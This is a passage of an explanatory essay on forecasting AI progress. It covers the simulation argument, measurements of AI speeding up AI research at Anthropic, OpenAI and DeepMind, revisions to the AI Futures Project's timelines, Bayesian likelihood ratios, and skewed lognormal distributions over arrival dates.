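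If we start running ancestor simulations ourselves, that could be much stronger evidence that we live in one. Bostrom and Kipping both argue that we should then conclude that we almost certainly do. Thomas disagrees, because most simulated worlds may contain no simulations of their own. In his example, the original world runs 100 simulations and each of those runs 100 more, so 99% of the 10,101 worlds contain no simulations.

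Which of them is right depends on what you believed beforehand. Someone who already accepts Thomas's arrangement starts with odds of 10,100 to 1 that she is simulated. If she finds simulations in her own world, she must be in either the original or one of the 100 worlds directly below it, so her odds fall to 100 to 1. Someone who starts with Kipping's 50% credence that nobody ever runs simulations has odds of about 1 to 1. The same discovery rules out that possibility and raises her odds to 100 to 1. If simulators never allow simulations inside simulations, anyone who finds one has proved that she lives in the original world.

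All of this evidence concerns detailed simulations of conscious people. AI systems that solve mathematical problems or write software are not such simulations, however capable they become, so their high benchmark scores are not evidence of this kind.

### Building a superintelligence

Bostrom sees one area where the hypothesis might matter a good deal in practice, which is superintelligent AI. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, it could affect what such an AI decides to do, and it may also be relevant to how people should create one. A superintelligence might reason its way to the simulation argument and act on the conclusion, whether or not its makers took the argument seriously.

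He develops the idea in a 2024 manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, which the website *The Simulation Argument* summarises. There may be a "cosmic host" of very powerful beings, possibly including our simulators, whose preferences or agreements amount to norms. If so, we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms and becomes a good cosmic citizen.

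This claim about priorities gives forecasters no reason to expect superintelligence sooner or later. It could in principle change what developers aim for, but only if they knew what the norms were. Greene points out that posthumans' moral beliefs are especially hard to predict because people's moral beliefs already differ so widely. A developer who wanted to follow Bostrom's advice today could do little more than try to build an AI that considers others' interests, which she already has good reasons to do.

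## Testing a scenario that leaves traces: AI that speeds up AI research

The claim that AI will take over AI research was once about as hard to test as the simulation hypothesis. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design an even better machine, which could do the same. For decades, doubters could only reply with other arguments. But AI has to help with research before it can take it over, and that help should be visible in how much of the work AIs do and how fast new models improve. In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published measurements of both.

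### When progress feeds itself

Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, for example by training an equally good model with half the computation. If AIs do the research, each such gain also increases the amount of research, because a company can run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so progress speeds up only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

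Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far). Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so they work twice as fast each time efficiency doubles. If *r* is 2, total research has to grow by only 41% to double efficiency, and each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

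| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1; if *r* is below 1, software still improves, but more and more slowly. In theory, an *r* of 2 would produce infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Physical limits would prevent that, but a great deal could change before they took effect.

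Research also needs computing power for experiments, which makes acceleration harder. Suppose that with a fixed amount of it, the speed of research grows only as the 0.3 power of the labour that goes in. A hundred times the labour would then make research about four times as fast, and *r* would have to exceed 3.3 for progress to keep accelerating. (Better software can make experiments cheaper too, which would lower that requirement.)

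AI can also speed up research without setting off an explosion. If it takes over tasks that used to hold people up, research might run at twice its old pace for a while and then slow again as ideas get harder to find. A forecaster needs more than one measurement of the pace to distinguish this from the start of an explosion, because the difference is whether the speed-up keeps growing.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

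The most discussed measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

This report finds that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate, which also takes the other evidence into account, is that the pace has doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. That estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

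The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternatives gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including other developers' models gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

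METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting people. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

A forecaster has to estimate AI's contribution from two uncertain figures, the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of that doubling on a logarithmic scale, AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues took from the report. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 if the overall speed-up were 1.3, and about 2.4 if it were 3. The 80% is also a judgement, so the full range is wider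 than 1.2 to 2.4.

### Why a twelvefold gain can mean a twofold speed-up

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. If research speed rises with the 0.3 power of labour, as in the earlier example, 12 times the labour would make research 2.1 times as fast. The exponent is invented, but the calculation shows how both figures could be right.

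The self-reports may also be much too high. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. OpenAI reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. With the same 0.3 power, that would speed up research by only 17%. The two companies surveyed people using different models, so the answers needn't agree, but a sevenfold difference is a good reason not to base a forecast on either.

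The experiments that should settle the matter have become hard to run. METR (2026) found that many software developers no longer wanted to take part in its study because they would have to do some of the work without AI. Those with the most to gain from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. A later METR survey asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work, which should rise less than their speed. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, compared with a median reported change in speed of 3 times. METR had tentative doubts even about the answers on value.

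### What other companies' data show

OpenAI has published a measure, pretraining loss, that depends less on anyone's opinion. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. It fits two straight lines to the results, in which the loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

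That dramatic change doesn't mean AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast. The earlier line is nearly flat even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. The steep line could therefore mean that AI sped up research, that OpenAI returned to a kind of training it had neglected, or both. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

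Google DeepMind gave a less dramatic account in October 2026, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment. But the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

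Something may have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have counted any useful help as a major factor. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a series of measurements. That finding also makes METR's report weaker evidence about AI in general. If the best models can double the pace of research at Anthropic, a forecaster would expect some effect at a competitor whose AI writes most of its code.

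OpenAI's breakdown by type of work could explain a small effect. Its agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the code that serves models to users. When one step still needs people, automating the others saves less time than their number suggests. Even if AI did eight days of a ten-day project instantly, the other two days would remain, so the project would go at most five times as fast.

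### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times as this evidence came in. It has changed its milestones as well as its dates. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman coder" is slightly stronger. A "superhuman AI researcher" is good enough that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

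| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | later than 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

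The forecast dates first moved later when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The group changed this assumption before anyone had measured the feedback loop directly.

Forecasters should move a date when their reasons change, although moving it can't show that the new date is right. Critics saw this change as a defeat. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, had already seized on Kokotajlo's later dates that November and declared that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term.

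By April 2026 most of the delay had gone. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to time horizons. METR had revised its tasks, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. His impression of that one model brought the date forward by more than six months, since a threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings at 4 months each.

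In August the group added a way to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain over working unaided, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of the gain at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, his rough lower bound, it would take 44 months.

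This method has a clearer endpoint than a time horizon does. Its results closely matched forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. The AI Futures Project admitted that its members might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. Within three months the group had moved its dates again, so the agreement between the methods protected against error less than it had seemed to.

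METR's report on Anthropic was the main cause of the November change, because it implied a speed-up that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance. The assumption the group had made more cautious in December 2025 now looked wrong.

Lifland and colleagues responded by extending several simple trends, most of which reached a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also filtered the thousands of possible futures that their model generates, keeping only those that matched the new estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027. When they also required the futures to match an AI speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because the speed-up grew that quickly in fewer of the remaining futures.

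Discarding the futures that don't match the evidence is a sensible way to apply Bayes' rule to a model. But if fewer than one future in 25 survives, the forecast depends on the model's most unusual settings, which its makers had the least reason to examine. The surprise could also mean that the model left something out, and the group says its attempts to explain what went wrong are highly preliminary. The February date should therefore carry less weight than the simple trends, though those also rely on Anthropic's data and don't amount to several independent confirmations.

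Zvi agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and notes that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Forecasters who believed that estimate had little left to learn from METR, but those who had dismissed it as marketing had more reason to update, because METR is independent and took no payment from Anthropic.

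### The case for doubt

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is far less capable in real research than forecasts of an imminent explosion require, and estimates that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to produce one. An explosion needs an *r* above 1. If we read Naam's estimate as an *r* of 0.1 to 0.2, the loop would fade almost at once. At 0.2, each doubling of software efficiency would take 16 times as long as the one before. On this view, AI could still be speeding up research today, but it would not produce an explosion.

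Naam's workplace data include hardly anything from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released figures of the same quality as its competitors'. So he and METR could both be right about the companies each examined. His figures also describe tasks that AIs complete alone, while METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to AIs assisting people. An assistant that often fails can still save people a lot of time if they can spot the failures quickly.

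Other sceptics expect the loop to stall at a step that AI can't do. Ord's doubts about whether AIs can choose good questions and invent new concepts are especially relevant here, because those skills determine which experiments a company runs. Forecasters call this research taste, and the AI Futures Project also treats it as a main constraint. But in August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. However, those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, while the best research ideas often take years to confirm.

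Research may also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A better kind of model can raise the growth rate even if AI did not help invent it. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies only to the current acceleration.

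When only the first Mythos model was available, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's later work makes both explanations less likely, because the acceleration continued in newer models and training compute had not grown faster than before. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well. This matters for forecasts to the end of 2027, because that rate adds a good deal less each year than growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

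The most serious difficulty is that outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said explaining what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and show competitors how to go faster.

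His reason is plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had something to gain from looking fast. Its earlier conduct, however, is evidence against exaggeration. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. If it had been trying to exaggerate, it would have rounded up. Forecasters should treat METR's report as the judgement of a well-informed witness, worth more than a company's own statement and less than data they could analyse themselves.

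### From 10% to 36%, or to 19%

Our forecaster again starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, this time that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027. She borrows Kokotajlo's 4% as the probability of seeing a speed-up this large by November 2026 if the scenario is false, and puts it at 20% if the scenario is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.04, or 5, so her odds rise to 5 to 9 and her credence to 36%.

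The result is very sensitive to the ratio:

| Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 69% |

Her updated probability also depends on her starting point. With a ratio of 5, someone who started at 1% would reach 5%, and someone who started at 30% would reach 68%.

There is also a mistake in her calculation. She hasn't observed a speed-up of 1.7. She has read an estimate that implies one, and the estimate could be wrong. Suppose that METR would always detect a speed-up this large, but would also report one 10% of the time when the real figure was smaller. The probability of such a report is then:

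- if the scenario is true: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28
- if the scenario is false: 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.136

The ratio falls from 5 to about 2.1, and her credence rises only to 19%. A fairly small chance of a false alarm has removed nearly two-thirds of the increase. The same chance also limits the ratio for any report from this source to 1/0.10, or 10, even if a large speed-up were certain under the scenario and impossible otherwise.

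A second measurement by other people at another company would therefore do more to rule out a false alarm than another analysis of Anthropic's data.

### Setting thresholds in advance

The forecaster invented her likelihood ratio after reading the news, when she could easily choose figures that suited a conclusion she already liked. She can guard against this next time by writing down the scenario's precursors before she observes them. Precursors are observations that should come before the scenario if it is on its way. For each one, she needs a threshold, a date, and the probability of reaching that threshold by that date with and without the scenario.

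Here is an invented list for June 2027:

| Precursor | Probability if the scenario is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator finds a second company progressing at 1.5 times its old rate or faster | 70% | 35% | 2 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI's agents complete 70% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone (35% in October 2026) | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.50 |
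| METR estimates Anthropic's pace at 3 times its historical rate or faster | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |

The last column is easy to forget. If the forecaster would raise her credence on seeing a threefold pace at Anthropic, she has to lower it when the date passes without one. If she knew that her credence would go up whatever happened, she should raise it now. Starting again from 10%, success would take her to 36% and failure to 5.8%. She expects the threshold to be met with a probability of 14% (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10), and averaging the two results with weights of 14% and 86% gives the original 10%.

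If all three thresholds are met, she shouldn't multiply the three ratios, because the same cause could explain all three results. Multiplying would give a combined ratio of 30 and a credence of 77%. The largest single ratio is 5, and a combined ratio somewhat above that would be safer.

Anthropic's experience shows how much the wording of a threshold matters. The company set thresholds in advance for how much AI could accelerate research before it had to treat the risk differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had also crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

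Disagreements like this are hard to avoid when the estimate is close to the threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, and Brinsa reports that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A good threshold therefore has to specify who measures, whether internal models count, and what happens if the interval includes the threshold. For a safety policy, it makes sense to act once the upper part of the interval crosses the threshold, because acting late could be disastrous, but a forecaster can make a smaller update instead.

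OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to track and report indicators of this kind. Without such a rule, a forecaster can check only the indicators that each company chooses to publish. If a company stops reporting one of the precursors on her list, she should ask how likely it would have been to stop under each hypothesis, rather than count the missing report as a failure to reach the threshold.

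Suppose the evidence does raise her probability for the scenario to 36%. She gave the benchmark threshold a 90% chance of being reached if AI takes over research and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so her overall forecast rises from 81% to just under 84%. Even that increase may be too large if she made her forecast by extending a recent trend, because her data already include any speedup from AI so far. The expected savings from the government office's $1 million plan, which would save $50 million if the scenario came true, rise from $5 million to about $18 million.

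## Giving arrival dates a wide and skewed distribution

Our forecaster now puts the chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2027 at between 19% and 36%. Most of her probability is therefore on later dates, but she hasn't decided whether that means 2029 or 2060, which matters to anyone planning a five-year project. She needs a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level, which forecasters call timelines.

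Timelines need both an early tail and a late one. Arrival could come early because AI companies may be further along than outsiders realise, as METR's report on Anthropic suggested. It could come late if AI lacks some ability that no benchmark measures, chips run short, or new laws slow development. A forecast of "2030, give or take two years" leaves almost no probability for 2027 or 2045, although well-informed people have defended both dates.

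### Why the late tail is longer

AI can't reach a future milestone before today, but it could reach it any number of years later than expected. This is one reason distributions over arrival dates are skewed to the right, with a long tail of late dates.

The arithmetic of growth also skews the distribution toward later dates. Suppose the milestone requires an 80% time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 3 hours, the horizon must double 9.4 times, which takes 3.1 years at three doublings a year. It would take 2.1 years at 4.5 doublings a year and 6.3 years at 1.5. An error of 1.5 doublings a year therefore moves the date about one year earlier or three years later, depending on its direction.

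The AI Futures Project also expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. If AI hasn't reached the milestone while both are growing fast, the remaining steps will take longer.

### Growth rate, finish line and model

On a steady trend, the wait is the number of doublings needed divided by the number of doublings per year. A forecaster can be wrong about either. Kokotajlo revised both in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update. With a starting point of 3 hours, his old figures imply a wait of five years and his new ones just over three.

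The time horizon needed for an automated coder may be the harder of the two to estimate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. The model can also be wrong, because the trend may bend or depend on something nobody has thought of.

Suppose the forecaster's median wait is four years. She thinks her estimate of the growth rate is typically off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, which is a standard deviation of about 0.6 in natural logarithms. She is equally unsure of the number of doublings needed, and her doubts about the model add an error with a standard deviation of 0.85. If the three errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.6² + 0.85²), or about 1.2.

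| Uncertainty she includes | Log standard deviation | 80% range for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.60 | 1.9 to 8.6 years |
| Growth rate and finish line | 0.85 | 1.3 to 11.9 years |
| Growth rate, finish line and model | 1.20 | 0.9 to 18.6 years |

If the errors tend to push the arrival date in the same direction, the range is wider still. A missing ability, for example, could both raise the level of capability required and slow growth toward it.

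Forecasters often allow for unknown problems by moving their dates later. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's results from the AI Futures Project's model were a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubled the chance that it would arrive after 2034. Lifland had made a similar correction in 2025, choosing a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder although his model's was December 2028. He was still glad of this in August, but by November his median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, was 2027. Forecasters can overlook things that speed AI up as well as problems that delay it.

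Halstead gave each simulated future a random maximum length for the next stage, from automated coding to AI that outdoes top experts, because the model left out faster chip production. He also gave each a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case a step nobody had modelled took time.

### One distribution, five possible headlines

The distribution in the last row of the table is a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. With a median of *m* and a log standard deviation of *s*:

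- the 10th and 90th percentiles are *m* × e^(−1.28*s*) and *m* × e^(1.28*s*)
- the mean is *m* × e^(*s*²/2)
- the most likely value is *m* × e^(−*s*²)

Suppose the forecaster uses this distribution for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any mental task, counting from the start of 2027.

| Summary | Wait | Date | Chance that AI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
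| 10th percentile | 0.9 years | November 2027 | 10% |
| Most likely value | 0.95 years | December 2027 | 12% |
| Median | 4 years | end of 2030 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.2 years | March 2035 | 73% |
| 90th percentile | 18.6 years | August 2045 | 90% |

Journalists could report any of these dates as "the forecast". One could write that the forecaster thinks AI is most likely to arrive in late 2027, and another that she expects it in 2035, and both would be quoting her correctly. The peak also depends on how she divides up the time. The curve is highest in December 2027, but by calendar year, 2028 is more likely than 2027 (16% to 12%).

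When a timeline is skewed, its median date also tends to move later as time passes without the milestone. Suppose AI has not reached the milestone by the end of 2030, and the forecaster has learned nothing else. Her median moves to the end of 2035, so after waiting the four years she expected, she now expects to wait five more. She is still using her original distribution, which gave even odds of a wait longer than four years, so critics would be wrong to accuse her of moving the goalposts.

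### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord made the fullest argument for wide distributions in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. He thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake because most people should have neither.

Ord's first reason for a wide distribution is that informed people disagree so much. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that to settle on a narrow range of years, you would have to be nearly sure that you see things more clearly than equally capable people who disagree with you. Many of them come from other fields and know things that you don't.

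He also points out that the people who disagree are themselves very unsure. Kokotajlo, who was known for short timelines, had a wide distribution at the time. For AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% during later terms.

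Ord's distribution is wider. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. But he is forecasting a different event, AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. Some of the eight-year gap between his median and Kokotajlo's may come from this difference in definition.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if some of the people who disagree deserve less trust. Superforecasters and experts have mostly underestimated benchmark progress, which is a reason to discount those who expect very slow progress. It isn't a reason to ignore them, since nobody has yet shown that accuracy in forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting dates decades away. Ord's argument doesn't require everyone's opinion to count equally. If the forecaster gives even a one-in-five chance that somebody with Erdil's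 views is right, her 90th percentile can't be 2032.

### Width as an excuse

Someone who answers "between 3 and 100 years" can keep that answer through almost any news, and nobody can prove it wrong for a century. Evidence is supposed to reduce uncertainty. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, the project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up".

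However, the same reply added that the uncertainty could easily grow if AI turned out to be further away. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose there is an even chance that AI needs only more of what companies are already doing, in which case the average wait is 2 years with a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise it needs some missing ability, and the average wait is 15 years with a standard deviation of 10. The forecaster's overall standard deviation is 9.6 years, which drops to 1 if she learns that nothing is missing and rises to 10 if she learns that something is. Finding out therefore lowers her variance (the square of the standard deviation) on average, from about 93 to 50, even though learning that an ability is missing makes her slightly less certain of the date.

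An early arrival can also count more against a wide forecast than the lack of one would count against a short forecast. Ord gives about a 10% chance of arrival within three years and 20% within five. Suppose he and Kokotajlo, who gives about 27% by the end of 2028, had been forecasting the same event in March. Its arrival by the end of 2028 would favour Kokotajlo's distribution by about 27 to 10, or 2.7 to 1. If 2028 ended without it, that would favour Ord's by only about 90 to 73, or 1.2 to 1.

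A forecaster can use a wide distribution as an excuse for never updating her probability of early arrival. To avoid this, she can write down the probability of arrival in each of the next few years and revise those numbers as evidence comes in, even if the overall range hardly changes.

### What the November updates changed

Kokotajlo is now a weaker example for Ord. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In March he had given only a 27% chance, with a deadline one year later, for a milestone that the group treats as the same one. The two forecasts aren't exactly comparable, because the new one assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and the group didn't make clear until August whether its forecasts assumed this. But he has clearly moved a lot of probability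 into a single year. Even the top of the group's range still leaves a 35% chance that such AI comes later, with no obvious limit on how much later.

Ord's argument from disagreement has held up better. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that most people in that community still thought extreme risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes how employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, doubted METR's report. They objected to its redactions or argued that Anthropic's progress came from its fast-growing spending on computing power. METR had rejected a version of the spending explanation, but outsiders can't check this because of the redactions. Even Zvi would be surprised but not shocked if, with nobody slowing it down, AI still fell well short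 of taking over research by the end of 2028.

The evidence also affects some milestones more than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A forecaster who agrees should move her date for automated research more than her date for AI that outdoes experts at everything, and keep a wide range for the time between the two.

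Ord gave 2038 as his median again in July 2026, while saying that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He doesn't appear to have published a new distribution since the November report, but we can estimate how the report might change one like his. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, and the evidence is three times as likely if AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the chance becomes 25%. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between later dates, her new median is her old 40th percentile, which on Ord's figures falls in the mid-2030s. Her new 90th percentile is her old 88th, so her distribution is still wide even though her chance of an early arrival has more than doubled.

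Politics may keep the distribution of arrival dates wide even if the technical evidence improves. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that well-known AI forecasters built their reputations on technical predictions. Most of the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more from now on, and finds that predictions are becoming less precise.

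The chance of a slowdown matters to anyone who borrows the AI Futures Project's figures. If a forecaster accepts a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 without a slowdown, and gives a 20% chance to a slowdown that would prevent that, her overall forecast is 40%.

### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose Anna's median wait is 2 years and Ben's is 20, each with a log standard deviation of 0.6. A forecaster who trusts them equally could average their medians, which gives 11 years, and keep the same spread. She could instead average the probabilities they give to each date, which produces a mixture of the two distributions.

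| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 years | 2 years | 4.3 years | 50% |
| Ben | 9.3 years | 20 years | 43 years | almost 0% |
| Averaged medians | 5.1 years | 11 years | 24 years | 0.2% |
| Equal mixture | 1.2 years | 6.3 years | 33 years | 25% |

Averaging the medians almost eliminates the chance of early arrival. Anna gives a 50% chance of arrival within two years, so if there is an even chance that she is right, the forecaster should give at least 25%, as the mixture does. But the mixture's median of about six years is a poor summary, because neither Anna nor Ben thinks AI is likely to arrive around then. The mixture gives only a 5% chance to the whole period from 5 to 8 years.

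If the forecaster trusts one of them more, she can give that one more weight. With 70% on Anna, the chance of arrival within two years is 35%. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to mix the distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023, which had similar shapes and overlapped a good deal despite their very different medians. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts were also mixtures. Each author chose weights for methods based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and company revenue.

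A mixture can be too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters both started at 10% and rose to 30% for independent reasons. Someone who learned both reasons should go to about 62%, but a mixture stays at 30%. This matters less when everyone has read the same METR report, as most people who forecast AI have. Before averaging, the forecaster should ask what each person knows that the others don't.

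### When a year becomes the forecast

Ord thinks most people would understand Kokotajlo's "four years" as something like "between three and five". In the lognormal example, which has the same median, AI has only a 17% chance of arriving in that window. He adds that people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened.

The title of *AI 2027* invited this misunderstanding. In *Comments on "AI 2027"*, Randaly (2025) found it very odd, since the authors' median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The year 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median a few years earlier, but by the time of writing it represented an early but plausible case. MIRI, which has long warned about AI, predicted a backlash in *Thoughts on AI 2027* if the year passed quietly. It also pointed out that nobody associated with the scenario was more than 95% sure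 of transformative AI within twenty years.

By January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were correcting news articles about their forecast dates. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) showed that their medians had shifted gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also changed the default settings of their public model from Lifland's estimates to Kokotajlo's.

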